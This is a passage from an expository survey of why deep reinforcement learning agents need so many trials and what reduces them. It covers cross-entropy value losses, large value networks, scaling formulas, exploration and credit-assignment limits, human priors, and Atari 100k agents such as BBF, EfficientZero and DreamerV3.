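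Across 60 Atari games, agents trained with HL-Gauss scored higher than those trained with squared error, but agents trained with two-hot scored lower, so spreading the target over several bins matters. The advantage of HL-Gauss over squared error was often larger with large networks. Farebrother's team trained agents with up to 44 million parameters on 63 variants of Asteroids. With squared error, performance fell sharply as the network grew beyond a medium size, while with HL-Gauss it rose slightly. When agents learned from fixed data from 40 games, those trained with squared error stopped improving as networks grew, while those trained with HL-Gauss kept improving up to the largest size, 80 million parameters. On a simulated robot that picks up kitchen objects, peak performance was 67% higher with HL-Gauss than with squared error.

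Farebrother's team found no benefit from keeping the bins, which limit how large a Q-value can get, while training with squared error. The cross-entropy loss itself must therefore be important. It helps partly because it handles noise better. When the researchers added random amounts to the rewards in a fixed dataset, HL-Gauss lost less performance than squared error. Their Atari games normally repeat the agent's previous action a quarter of the time, whatever it chooses. Without this randomness, the two losses did about equally well. The team also concluded that cross-entropy helps a network keep up with moving targets, which would reduce one of the causes of plasticity loss.

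Classification adds three settings: the range of values, the number of bins and the width of the bell curve. The best width, measured in units of value rather than in bins, was about the same with 21 bins as with 201, so it may need little retuning when the number of bins changes. The range still has to suit the task's rewards.

### Networks built to be large

Nauman's team introduced BRO, a version of SAC with a value network of about 5 million parameters, seven times the usual size. It applies layer normalisation after every dense layer except the last and uses *residual blocks*, which add their input to their output, so that each block only has to learn a correction. It also uses weight decay, full resets and exploration that favours actions whose value might be high. On 40 control tasks with ten seeds each, BRO beat all the other agents tested after a million steps. On seven of the hardest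 tasks, the model-based agent TD-MPC2 needed about 2.5 times as many steps to match BRO.

Increasing network size raised scores more than adding updates. A network with 26 million parameters and one update per step scored clearly higher than a small one with 15 updates per step, in a third of the training time. Growing the network to 5 million parameters gave most of the gain. Enlarging the policy network, however, did not help and sometimes hurt performance.

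The architecture performed poorly inside standard SAC, without BRO's resets, weight decay and exploration. Some of these additions mattered less as the network grew. Optimistic exploration and small batches helped networks of 1 and 5 million parameters but not the one with 26 million, which also did almost as well without resets. So enlarging a stable network can replace some remedies for plasticity loss, although merely widening DQN did not.

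*SimBa* (2024) suggests that residual connections and layer normalisation help because they give the network a simpler function before training. It measures simplicity by how smooth the function is, averaged over 100 random starting points. Both components made the function simpler, and combining them had the strongest effect. Architectures with simpler starting functions also got higher returns on dog and humanoid tasks. This is a correlation, and the same components also keep signals and gradients under control, so simplicity may not be the cause.

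SimbaV2, a 2025 successor, also normalises the network's features. Fu, Rybkin and colleagues (*Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL*, 2025) used SimbaV2 and BRO to study how network size interacts with other settings. They varied the width of the value network from 256 to 4,096 units and found that small networks did best with small batches. Larger batches made a small network fit its training targets better but increased its error on held-out transitions. Large networks could use much larger batches before this error rose.

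To find out why, the researchers trained a second network to fit the main network's targets without influencing them. Even a large second network had high held-out errors when the main network was small, while a smaller one did well when the main network was large. The small main network's chief weakness was therefore the poor targets it produced. Supervised learning does not benefit from size in this way, because a larger classifier does not improve its own labels.

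### Predicting good settings from small runs

Stable networks make it possible to ask how much data and computing power an agent will need. Rybkin, Nauman and colleagues (2025), in *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably*, measured how many environment steps agents need to reach a given score at different replay ratios. For BRO on the Control Suite, they found

steps needed = D × (1 + (replay ratio / 0.45)^−0.74)

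where D is a minimum for each task that no number of updates can reduce. The best batch size was proportional to (replay ratio)^−0.47 and the best learning rate to (replay ratio)^−0.26. A larger batch or learning rate at a high replay ratio increases the risk of overfitting and plasticity loss. The formulas give these values, with the last three columns relative to one update per step:

| Updates per step | Steps needed | Batch size | Learning rate | Computation |
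|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.55 D | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.33 D | 0.72 | 0.84 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 1.20 D | 0.52 | 0.70 | 1.6 |
| 8 | 1.12 D | 0.38 | 0.58 | 2.2 |

Going from one update per step to eight therefore reduces the experience needed by 28% and takes about 2.2 times as much computation. Each doubling saves less than the one before, and no replay ratio can save more than about 36%.

Fu and Rybkin's later study adds a similar term for network size, so the data needed also fall towards a minimum as the network grows. The fitted formula was off by 10% on the combinations used to fit it and by 18% on larger or smaller ones. Compared with raising the replay ratio and network size together in the predicted proportion, raising only the replay ratio required 26% more data on average, and enlarging only the network required 11% more. Fu and colleagues suggest starting with a larger network and slightly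 more updates per step.

With these relations, researchers can do most of the tuning for a large run on smaller ones. The exponents are the same across a benchmark, but the constants vary by task. On four robot tasks from another collection, OpenAI Gym, the constant for the learning rate ranged from 0.000135 for the ant to 0.00186 for the half-cheetah, a factor of 14. Someone with a new task would still have to find its constants by experiment.

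Tuning the batch size and learning rate for each replay ratio takes many runs. Rybkin's team lists four replay ratios, five batch sizes and four learning rates for the Control Suite, which make 80 combinations. The best batch size and learning rate were almost unrelated, so one can tune them separately with 36 combinations, or 360 runs with ten seeds each. This is worthwhile before a very large run or a long series of runs on the same task, but not for training one small agent.

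The formulas also leave out many settings. Rybkin and colleagues did not vary the discount factor, and they name weight decay and reset frequency as open questions. But errors in the predicted values may not matter much. Fu's formula missed the best batch size by 49% on average, yet batches two to four times too large increased the data needed by only 18%.

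## Why do agents need so many trials?

The human reference player for the Atari games practised each one for about two hours. The agents' standard budget of 200 million frames, about 39 days of play, is over 450 times as long. Researchers keep to this budget mainly so that they can compare their results with DQN's, according to *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017). Harder games have taken far more:

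| Learner | Task | Experience |
|---|---|---|
| Human reference player | One Atari game | 2 hours |
| DQN | One Atari game | 39 days |
| Agent57 | Beating the human baseline on all 57 Atari games | 42 years |
| AlphaStar | StarCraft II | Up to 200 years per agent |
| OpenAI Five | Dota 2 | 45,000 years |

Synced (2022) reported that Agent57, from 2020, needed nearly 80 billion frames. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) gives a figure of 200 years of play for the program that beat professional players of StarCraft II, a strategy game. Vinyals and Silver, two of the program's developers, said in a public question-and-answer session that this was about 10 million games. This count excludes the human games that the program imitated before it started reinforcement learning.

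OpenAI Five used PPO to learn Dota 2, a game between two teams of five, by playing against itself. It played the equivalent of 45,000 years in ten months, according to OpenAI (2019), and then beat the world champions. At 7.5 decisions per second of play, that is about 10 trillion environment steps.

A robot cannot gather experience this quickly. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Jeen, 2024) observes that hard problems typically take billions of interactions. At 20 decisions a second, a single robot would have to run for more than a year and a half, without stopping for falls or repairs, to reach one billion. Real robots also wear out and damage things, and a laboratory has only a few of them. *Quo Vadis, World Modeling?* (2026) lists these problems among the reasons to train elsewhere. OpenAI trained a policy entirely in simulation to turn a block with a robotic hand, using the same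 system it used for Dota 2, and then ran the policy on a physical hand.

### Searching for the first reward

An agent learns nothing from rewards until it finds one. Suppose a lock opens only after 20 correct left-or-right choices and gives no sign of progress before then. There are 1,048,576 possible sequences, the same as the number of leaves in the earlier tree with one prize. An agent that never repeats a sequence needs about half a million attempts on average. An agent that guesses at random needs about a million, and there is a 37% chance that it will still have failed to open the lock after that many. Each additional choice doubles the average number of attempts.

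No algorithm can average fewer than half a million attempts, because each failed attempt rules out only one sequence. Li proves a more general result by comparing such tasks to choosing among slot machines, with one machine for each end point the agent's policies can reach. Finding a good end point is at least as hard as finding a good machine, even if the agent already knows where every action leads. If the payouts are random, the agent has to try each machine on the order of 1/ε² times to find one within ε of the best. With a million end points and ε = 0.1, that is about 100 million attempts, ignoring constant factors.

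Small changes to the lock make it much easier for an agent that remembers its mistakes. Suppose the agent can see its position and a wrong choice sends it back to the start, as in the combination-lock task described earlier. Random choices still take about 2.1 million steps on average to get 20 right in a row. An agent that remembers which choices were wrong, and goes straight back to the furthest position it has reached, opens the lock in about 125 steps, so nearly all of the random agent's steps on this version are due to the way it explores.

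DQN explores much like the random agent, because it occasionally acts at random and has no plan for reaching places it has not yet seen. Random actions are enough in Breakout, where a few lucky bounces earn points, but not in a game whose first reward comes after a long series of correct moves.

### How much an outcome reveals

Rewards also carry little information once the agent finds them. An episode that can only pass or fail provides at most one bit, the amount in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. If the agent succeeds with probability p, the average information in bits is

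H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

*Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) derives the maximum at p = 0.5 and gives the value for one success in eight. The same formula gives the other rows:

| Chance of success | Information per episode |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 bit |
| 1 in 8 | 0.54 bits |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.011 bits |
| 1 in 1,048,576 (the lock) | 0.00002 bits |

Specifying the lock's combination takes 20 bits. At 0.00002 bits per attempt, that requires about a million attempts, in line with the count above. For comparison, a photograph's label provides about 10 bits if it is one of 1,000 equally likely categories. An agent that succeeds once in 1,000 episodes needs nearly 900 episodes to get as much information from its rewards.

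A pass-or-fail reward also does not show which step the agent needs to correct. *STRIDE* (2026) points out that attempts with completely different mistakes can get the same score.

These limits apply only to the reward. Every Atari step also produces a new screen, which contains far more than one bit about how the game works. DQN uses that screen only to compute the target for a Q-value, whereas an agent that learns to predict the next screen can learn from every step, even when it scores nothing. Information is therefore scarce partly because of the task and partly because the algorithm leaves much of it unused.

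### Which decision earned the reward?

When a reward arrives, the agent has to work out which of its earlier actions led to it. Algorithms that train a policy directly, such as PPO, make an action more likely if a high return followed it. But the return also depends on everything else that happened in the episode.

A small example shows how this noise grows. Suppose that only the first decision matters. The agent goes left or right with equal probability, and going right adds 1 to the return. Each of the other H − 1 steps in the episode adds 1 or subtracts 1 at random, whatever the agent does. A parameter θ controls the probability of going right, which is 1/(1 + e^−θ). The simplest policy-gradient method estimates how the expected return changes with θ from a single episode:

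estimate = ½ × return after going right, or −½ × return after going left

On average this equals ¼, which is the correct slope. Its variance, however, is (H − 1)/4 + 1/16, so its standard deviation is about half the square root of H. Averaging over n episodes divides the variance by n. To bring the remaining noise down to half the size of the signal, the agent needs about 16H episodes:

| Steps per episode | Noise in one estimate | Episodes needed | Steps needed |
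|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 1,600 | 160,000 |
| 1,000 | 16 | 16,000 | 16 million |
| 20,000 | 71 | 320,000 | 6.4 billion |

Episodes in the last row are as long as a game of Dota 2. The number of episodes needed grows in proportion to episode length, and the total number of steps grows with the square of that length. All of this experience goes into a single reliable update of one parameter.

PPO reduces the noise by giving less weight to later rewards. With γ at 0.99 and λ at 0.95, a reward k steps later has a direct weight of 0.9405 to the power k. In the example, this limits the variance of the later rewards to about 8, however long the episode is. But a reward 100 steps away has a direct weight of only 0.2%. For a decision with such a delayed effect, the agent has to rely on its learned value function, which also takes data to train and can be wrong.

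The noise measured in large systems is consistent with this explanation. *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (2018) reports a *gradient noise scale*, roughly the number of samples at which the noise in an averaged update is as large as the signal. It was at least 10 million for Dota 2 with full teams, and lower for a restricted one-against-one version. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of game length, because the two versions differ in many other ways, and the researchers suspected that the greater variety of situations in the full game caused the difference.

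*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes the training of OpenAI Five. Each update used one to three million steps. The team rewarded the agent for events such as collecting resources, as well as for winning, and found these extra rewards important for successful training. The extra rewards shorten the delay between a decision and its reward.

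With this much data, PPO could learn from quite distant rewards. The team took a skilled agent whose discount factor gave it a horizon of about three minutes and continued its training with longer horizons. Its win rate kept rising up to the longest horizons tested, which were 6 to 12 minutes, or 2,700 to 5,400 steps. Agents can therefore learn from delayed rewards, though doing so takes a lot of data.

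### What a long horizon costs in a table

The theory of learning with a table of values gives an exact account of one more cost. It assumes a simulator that can start from any state and action, so there is no need to explore, and a separate table entry for each pair, so there is no misspecification. Azar, Munos and Kappen (2012), in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, proved that the number of samples needed per state-action pair is of order

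1 / ((1 − γ)³ε²)

up to constants and a logarithm, where ε is the permitted error in the Q-values. The result is a *minimax* bound, which means that the best algorithm achieves it and no algorithm can beat it on the hardest problems.

The cube comes from errors that add up. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, values range from 0 to 100, and the agent effectively sums about 100 future rewards. If the value of the next state could vary by around 100 at every step, n samples would leave an error of about 100/√n per step. Over 100 steps, the error would add up to 10,000/√n, and the agent would need 100 million samples to reduce it to 1.

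But the noise cannot be that large at every step. The return as a whole varies by at most about 100, so its variance is at most about 10,000. Spread over 100 steps, that is a variance of 100 per step, or a typical variation of 10. The errors now add up to 1,000/√n, and a million samples are enough for an error of 1. That is the figure the formula gives. Its dependence on the horizon looks less severe if the permitted error grows with the range of the values:

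| γ | Range of values | Samples per pair for an error of 1 | Samples per pair for an error of 1% of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 to 10 | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| 0.99 | 0 to 100 | 1 million | 1 million |
| 0.999 | 0 to 1,000 | 1 billion | 10 million |

*Bellman Residual Bracketing* (2026) has since settled the number up to constant factors, but calls the setting highly idealized. For agents that must explore on their own, Steier cites a bound of order SAH³/ε² episodes, with S states, A actions and H steps per episode. In a 10-by-10 grid with four moves and 100 steps per episode, finding a policy that scores within 1 point of the best (ε = 1), out of a possible 100, could take 400 million episodes, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors.

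The bound of 400 million episodes applies to the hardest possible environments, in which randomness hides small differences between actions. An ordinary maze of that size needs fewer. If every move always has the same result, the agent can learn the whole maze by trying each of its 400 moves once.

*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* compares DQN with the Brute, a simple program that stores every sequence of actions it has tried and repeats the best one, with occasional changes. The Brute exploited the fact that the Atari games were originally deterministic, so the same actions always led to the same outcome. After 50 million frames of Asterix, it averaged 6,909 points, against 3,501 for DQN. When the game was changed to repeat the previous action at random a quarter of the time, the Brute's score fell to 308, while DQN's fell only to 3,123. DQN therefore uses part of its experience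 to learn responses that work in more than one exact sequence of events, which the Brute never learns.

These counts do not apply to games played from images, where a network replaces the table. However, the exponential bounds for misspecified approximators show that learning with a network can still take an impractical number of trials.

### What people know before they start

A person who sees a ladder in a new game expects to climb it, but an agent with random initial parameters doesn't even have the concept of an object. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) hid the visual cues that such knowledge depends on to measure how much it helps people.

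They built a game in which the player has to fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding spikes and an enemy. The only reward comes at the end, and the players received no instructions about the goal. Each version had 120 new players, recruited online, and the same layout and solution. Only the appearance changed:

| Version of the game | Minutes to finish | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
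| Plain coloured blocks instead of recognisable objects | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Misleading pictures, such as coins and ice cream for dangers | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Empty space that looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| As above, and every platform and ladder looks different | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| Decoy blocks everywhere, hiding which ones are objects | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All of these kinds of cue hidden at once | 20 | 40 |

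Hiding everything made people about 11 times slower. General knowledge mattered more than specific knowledge, since players lost more time when they could not tell where the objects were than when they could see the objects but not recognise them. In the original game, nearly everyone went to the key before the door, but when the objects were shown as plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players reached the key first.

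The 20 minutes may understate the difficulty, because play stopped after 30 minutes and many people gave up on the hardest version even though the researchers raised the pay. The players also still knew a lot, such as that things fall and that the left arrow key moves a character left. The researchers themselves had great trouble finishing a version that hid the visual cues, reversed gravity and shuffled the keys all at once, even after hundreds of earlier games.

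The full game was too hard for the agents of the time, so Dubey's team compared people with agents on a smaller one. People finished it with about 3,000 key presses, or 6,500 when unfamiliar textures hid what things were. A standard agent was still far from finishing after 10 million steps. An agent with a curiosity bonus, which rewards it for reaching situations it predicts badly, needed about 4 million steps with or without the unfamiliar textures.

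So people needed about 1,300 times fewer inputs than the agent when the cues were visible, and about 600 times fewer when they were hidden. Hiding the textures closed only a small part of the gap in this game. The rest could come from knowledge the players kept, better ways of learning, or both, and the experiment cannot separate these. The agent's average also covers only successful runs, which makes the agent look faster than it was.

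The agent had some built-in knowledge too. It took nearly twice as long when similar things no longer looked alike, probably because its convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere in the image. Prior knowledge can also mislead. In another small game, people walked straight to a princess, which ended the game, and missed the rewards hidden along other routes. An agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

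### Is the human comparison fair?

The comparison is unfair to the agent as a test of learning algorithms alone, because the reference player's two hours leave out a lifetime of seeing, moving and playing other games. By the age of 20, someone awake for 16 hours a day has had about 117,000 hours of experience, more than 100 times what DQN gets for one game. Evolution may also have supplied useful knowledge, which Jeen calls perhaps the most popular explanation for the gap.

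The comparison is fairer as a guide to how much new data someone has to collect. A person can use earlier experience in every new game without collecting it again. An ordinary DQN agent starts again with random parameters for each new game, so it has to repeat its 39 days.

The humans and agents in these comparisons often reach different levels of skill. A person with two hours of practice is not an Atari expert, whereas OpenAI Five beat the best team in the world. It is fairer to compare OpenAI Five with a professional who has practiced for perhaps 10,000 hours, but the agent still played nearly 40,000 times as much. The professional's lifetime of other experience would account for only a small part of that difference.

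OpenAI Five also had help that a human player does not get. At each step it received about 16,000 numbers describing the game, instead of reading the screen. Hand-written rules handled some choices, such as what order to buy items in, and it played only 17 of the 117 available characters. Without this help, it would probably have needed even more than 45,000 years of play.

### Costs of the task and costs of the method

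If a new algorithm learns the same task from less experience, the task did not require the extra experience the old one used. Much of the experience in the table at the start of this section was avoidable in this sense. MEME, a successor to Agent57, beat the human baseline on all 57 games with 390 million frames, about 200 times fewer than Agent57 used.

BBF reached its human-level IQM within the Atari 100k budget of 111 minutes of play per game. *Bigger, Better, Faster* (Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2023) reports that DQN and Rainbow need at least 16 times as much play to reach that level. BBF's parameters start out random, so an agent can learn these games quickly without human knowledge of objects. But BBF's designers chose its architecture and settings after years of research on the same games. That research is also a form of prior knowledge, and the gameplay used in it does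 not count towards the 111 minutes.

Some of OpenAI Five's experience went into adapting to changes in the project. During the ten months of training, the developers changed the game version, the rewards and the network more than twenty times and carried the trained agent over each time. They then trained a new agent from scratch with the final design. Training took two months and about 20% of the computation, and the new agent won over 98% of its games against the original. The final design would have been hard to find without the earlier changes, so the developers could only shorten training this way afterwards, just as tuned settings shorten training only after someone has tuned them.

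The developers also used extra experience to save time. In small tests, making the batch eight times larger let the agent reach a given level with 2.5 times fewer updates, so it learned in less time but used about 3.2 times as much experience. This trade makes sense for a game that runs on thousands of computers, but not for a single robot.

PPO also needs more data because it discards samples after using them, and this is hard to avoid. When Berner's team used each sample two or three times, learning could take twice as many updates, and using it eight times could prevent the agent from learning to play competently. Using each sample twice halves the new data needed per update, so an agent that then needs twice as many updates uses just as much data overall. DQN can reuse its data more, but only through off-policy learning, which can make its value estimates grow out of control.

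A lower bound is a number of trials that no algorithm can do without. The lock without hints takes any agent half a million attempts on average, unless the agent already knows something about the combination. The bounds for tables also hold for every algorithm, but only on the hardest problems of a given size, so they do not give a minimum for Breakout or for a particular robot. For those tasks, the fewest trials any agent has needed so far is only an upper limit on the minimum.

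## What cuts the number of trials, and at what cost?

On Atari 100k, which allows agents 100 thousand environment steps per game, the interquartile mean (IQM) score rose almost sixfold between 2019 and 2023, from 0.183 for DER, the retuned version of Rainbow, to 1.045 for BBF. Agents now learn more from each step, but they need more computation and more settings.

### How BBF uses two hours of play

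Schwarzer and colleagues built BBF in 2023, mostly from existing parts. It makes eight updates per step, or 800,000 in a full run. DER makes one update per step, and DQN makes one every four steps. So many updates would normally damage the network's ability to learn, so BBF partly resets its network every 40,000 updates. This happens every 5,000 steps, which is less than six minutes of play. Each reset gives the last layers new random parameters and moves the convolutional layers' parameters halfway towards random values.

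BBF changes two settings during the first 10,000 updates after each reset. The number of real rewards before the bootstrapped guess falls from 10 to 3. A high number spreads information about rewards quickly but leaves larger errors in the final values, so BBF starts high to learn quickly and then lowers the number to learn more accurately. The discount factor, γ, rises from 0.97 to 0.997, which extends the agent's effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), from about 33 steps to 333, or from two seconds of play to 22.

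BBF's network has 15 layers with residual connections, each four times the usual width, and trains with weight decay. In a second task, called self-prediction, the network uses the current screen and the next few actions to predict its own internal description of the screens that follow. It can learn from this even when the score doesn't change.

Schwarzer's team tested each part by removing or changing it separately, with 15 runs per game. Performance fell substantially without self-prediction, and resets were clearly important too. Fixing the number of real rewards at either 3 or 10 was much worse than letting it fall. Weight decay helped more at eight updates per step than at two. Earlier agents on this benchmark often had no target network, but one was critical with BBF's large network. Because the parts depend on one another, these tests don't show how much each contributes on its own.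 For example, the performance of BBF's predecessor, SR-SPR, collapsed when the team enlarged its network without the other changes.

Results from a different agent show more clearly how much prediction tasks can add. In *NASDAQ*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a model-free agent to predict the next screen as well as its Q-values. This raised its IQM on Atari 100k from 0.23 to 0.36, and adding predictions of the rewards over the next few steps raised it to 0.42. On control tasks with low-dimensional inputs, such as joint positions, adding reward prediction slightly lowered the scores.

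BBF takes about ten hours per game on half of an A100 graphics processor, or five to six GPU-hours. That is practical for one agent, but the published scores average 50 runs on each of 26 games, which takes at least 6,500 GPU-hours. With two updates per step, BBF needs only about a quarter of the computation, but its IQM drops to 0.84. BBF also has at least eight more settings than a plain agent: the interval and strength of the resets, the second values for γ and the number of real rewards, the length of their schedule, the weight decay, the network's width and the weight of the prediction task.

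### Planning with a learned model

EfficientZero, from 2021, had already reached an IQM of 1.020 with a different method. It learns a model that predicts what follows an action, given a compressed description of the screen. The agent uses this model to look ahead before each move.

With 18 actions, there are 1.9 million sequences of five moves, too many to try. EfficientZero uses *Monte Carlo tree search*, which mostly extends sequences that have looked good so far, along with some it has rarely tried. It uses the learned value function to evaluate the positions at the ends of these sequences.

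Suppose the value function rates moving right at 3 and moving left at 2. The search finds that moving right leads to a position worth 0, with no reward on the way, while moving left leads to a reward of 1 and a position worth 2. Ignoring discounting, left is worth 3 and right is worth 0. The agent can switch to left without losing a ball in the real game. But if the model is wrong about where the ball will go, the search can replace a good choice with a bad one.

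Planning takes a lot of computation because the agent runs the model many times for each real move. By Schwarzer's figures, EfficientZero trains for 8.5 hours on four graphics processors, or 34 GPU-hours per game, and also needs about 512 processor cores. It also replays slightly more stored data per step than BBF, because although it makes only 1.2 updates per step, its batches are eight times as large.

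### Training on imagined experience

DreamerV3 uses a learned model of the game to produce training data. The model compresses each screen into a short code and learns to predict the next code, the reward and whether the episode continues. The agent then starts from stored situations and continues playing inside the model. Its policy and value function learn only from these simulated sequences, while the model learns from data from the real game. In principle, the agent can try actions inside the model that it never took in the real game.

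Errors can build up over an imagined sequence. If the model has a 2% chance of losing track of the ball at each step, it will lose track of it in 26% of 15-step sequences and 64% of 50-step sequences.

DreamerV3 uses one configuration for many kinds of task, so users don't have to retune its 41 settings for each one. But a configuration that works on many tasks may not be the best for any of them. On Atari 100k, DreamerV3's IQM is a little over 0.5, about half of BBF's.

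Imagined data can also make an agent worse. In *Stealing That Free Lunch*, Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2024) studied MBPO, which adds imagined transitions to the data of the model-free agent SAC. By default, 95% of each training batch is imagined. MBPO consistently learned faster than SAC on six OpenAI Gym tasks. But on six of 15 DeepMind Control Suite tasks, which use the same physics engine, MBPO never did better than acting at random, even though SAC learned those six. ALM, another agent that trains on imagined data, failed in the same way.

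Barkley and Fridovich-Keil then let MBPO use the simulator itself in place of the learned model. With perfect predictions, the agent could learn tasks it had completely failed before, but it still did not consistently beat SAC on four of the six tasks tested. Resetting the networks helped on some tasks, but SAC with the same resets did better on most of them. They concluded that the gap was fundamental.

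Their follow-up, *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL* (Barkley and Fridovich-Keil, 2025), suggests that this claim was too strong. It found two faults in how MBPO trains its model. First, one network predicts both the next state and the reward, and it is trained to minimize the sum of their squared errors. If the errors are around 10 for the state and 0.1 for the reward, the state counts 10,000 times as much, so the network hardly learns the reward. On a task where a humanoid has to stand up, the predicted rewards were close to zero even when the real ones were much higher. Second, the network predicts the next state as a change from the current one instead of directly, which made its predictions on this task much less certain.

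Rescaling the targets and predicting the next state directly fixed most of the failures. The repaired agent beat SAC on five of the seven tasks that the follow-up counts as complete failures, and it kept its strong results on Gym. For years, users had tested MBPO mainly on Gym, where the faults did little harm. The perfect-model result is still unexplained, because a perfect model has neither fault.

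### A good agent with a poor model

An agent can play well even if its model of the game is unreliable. Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, trained five agents that learn from imagined experience, then froze their finished models. Inside each frozen model, they trained a new policy from scratch and tested it in the real game. Pong scores run from −21 to 21:

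| Agent | Original policy | New policy trained in the frozen model |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −5.5 | −20.9 |
| DIAMOND | 19.7 | −9.6 |
| TWISTER | 17.7 | −13.3 |
| Simulus | 20.8 | −11.6 |
| STORM | 18.7 | −21.0 |

In the frozen models, balls vanished, reversed direction for no reason or bounced off nothing. The team repeated the test on all 26 games for every agent except DIAMOND, and the new policies did worse on 22 to 26 of them. The results come from one training run per agent, but such large drops in all five agents are unlikely to be due to chance.

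One explanation is that during normal training the model only has to be accurate for behavior close to the agent's current behavior. If the policy starts to exploit a mistake in the model, the model can learn from the next real games and correct it. When a new policy trains in a frozen model, such mistakes stay uncorrected. To test this explanation, Lu's team froze the models partway through training and let the policies keep learning. DreamerV3 and DIAMOND got worse, but Simulus did not, so the explanation covers only some of the agents. For the others, it is unclear why the original policy did so much better than the new one.

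Putting extra weight on the pixels around the ball when training the model raised the new policies' scores by 6 to 12 points for four of the five agents. None came close to 21, and a person had to specify that the ball matters.

### The best results so far

Since EfficientZero, the highest IQM on Atari 100k has barely moved:

| Agent | Year | Mean | Median | IQM | Games above human level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
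| EfficientZero | 2021 | 1.945 | 1.116 | 1.020 | 14 of 26 |
| BBF | 2023 | 2.247 | 0.917 | 1.045 | 12 |
| DreamerV3 | 2023 | 1.150 | 0.575 | 0.521 | 10 |
| DIAMOND | 2024 | 1.459 | 0.373 | 0.641 | 11 |
| DyMoDreamer | 2025 | 1.566 | 0.713 | – | – |
| Simulus | 2025 | 1.609 | 0.737 | 0.913 | 12 |
| EASimulus | 2026 | 1.818 | 0.773 | 1.004 | 12 |
| Agent of Chen and colleagues | 2026 | 1.799 | 1.045 | 1.070 | – |

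The first two rows come from Schwarzer's team. *From Observations to Events* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the figures for DreamerV3, DIAMOND, Simulus and EASimulus. The last row is the agent with controlled bootstrapping described earlier.

Four agents have an IQM between 1.00 and 1.07, but the data aren't sufficient to rank them. EfficientZero's scores come from only three runs per game and EASimulus's from five. Peng's team presents EASimulus as the first agent with a learned model to exceed an IQM of 1, but their comparison leaves out agents that search ahead, such as EfficientZero.

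The choice of average can greatly affect how an agent compares with humans. *DyMoDreamer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a mean of 157% of the human score but a median of 71%, so the agent scored 71% or less on about half the games. EASimulus has a similar gap because a few high scores raise its mean. It scores 8.2 times the human level on Breakout, 7.3 times on Boxing and 7.0 times on Krull, and these three games provide nearly half of its mean over all 26.

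The choice of summary statistic can also reverse a ranking. DIAMOND has a higher mean than DreamerV3 but a lower median. BBF has an IQM above 1 although it beats the human player on only 12 games. The IQM also hides the failure of BBF and EASimulus in Private Eye, where a player has to explore many scenes. BBF scores 41 and EASimulus 100, while the human player scores 69,571.

Different teams can also report different scores for the same agent. DreamerV3's published score on Pong is −4.0. Lu's team got −5.5, but Peng's team got 17.1 with a different implementation.

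DyMoDreamer and EASimulus both give more weight to things that move. DyMoDreamer compares consecutive screens and gives the model a second input showing only the areas that changed. EASimulus learns to predict which pixels will change. Emphasizing movement suits games such as Pong, where the ball is tiny, and adds little computation. DyMoDreamer trains on a game in about 5.5 hours on one consumer graphics card. It also keeps the ordinary input because some important objects stay still, such as the carrots that the player has to protect in Gopher.

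### Recorded data and demonstrations

An agent can also start from experience that someone else has collected. In the earlier lock with 20 left-or-right choices, a single demonstration replaces about half a million attempts. Demonstrations help most on tasks like this, where rewards are rare and the hard part is finding the first one. But someone has to be able to do the task, and the total effort includes their practice.

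A single mistake can put a policy that only imitates in a situation the demonstrations don't cover. If it departs from the demonstrations 1% of the time, it has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 100 steps. AlphaStar still needed up to 200 years of play after imitating human games.

Learning from recordings alone gives uneven results. In the tests by Omi and colleagues, where a score of 1 matches the dataset's average return, plain imitation with the better settings reached 1.20 on Alien and 1.10 on Atlantis but only 0.24 on Assault. None of the value-learning methods scored above 0.25 on Assault, so using the same recordings more carefully was not enough. Schwarzer's team notes that such agents may stop improving unless they can interact with the environment.

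General knowledge from other sources does not yet replace practice on Atari games. In *AtariBench* (2026), agents each trained on a single game beat general vision-language models on 14 of 16 games.

### Many simulators at once

Running many copies of a simulator collects data faster but doesn't reduce the number of steps the agent needs. A thousand simulated robots can complete a billion steps in 14 hours, while one real robot would need more than a year and a half to complete the same number.

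Agents trained this way often make fewer updates per step. *When Does Non-Uniform Replay Matter in Reinforcement Learning?* (Korniak, Czarnecki et al., 2026) compares FastTD3, which makes one update every 64 steps, with BRO, which makes ten updates per step, or 640 times as many for the same amount of experience. Making many updates per step is sensible for a real robot, where steps are slow to collect. With thousands of simulated robots, collecting new data can take less time than making another update.

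When an agent reuses its data so little, the choice of which transitions to replay matters more. Korniak's team sampled newer transitions more often but kept old ones available for sampling. For an agent learning many humanoid tasks at once, this raised the average score over training by 12.9% compared with sampling all transitions uniformly. Another method favoured recent data just as strongly on average but sampled from a narrower range, and its score was 41.4% lower than with uniform sampling. Favouring recent data hardly helped when agents made many updates per step.

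The better method adds one setting and almost no computation. Parallel simulation takes more work, because someone has to build a simulator that resembles the real task closely enough for the policy to work there.

### Do agents tuned to Atari do as well elsewhere?

BBF was developed on the 26 games of Atari 100k, so its score there could overstate how well it learns in general. It was therefore also tested on 29 other Atari games, using the version of Atari that sometimes repeats the previous action at random. BBF scored lower on these games, but so did DQN. On both sets, BBF after two hours of play roughly matched DQN trained on 500 times as much data. Most of BBF's components helped even more on the new games than on the original 26.

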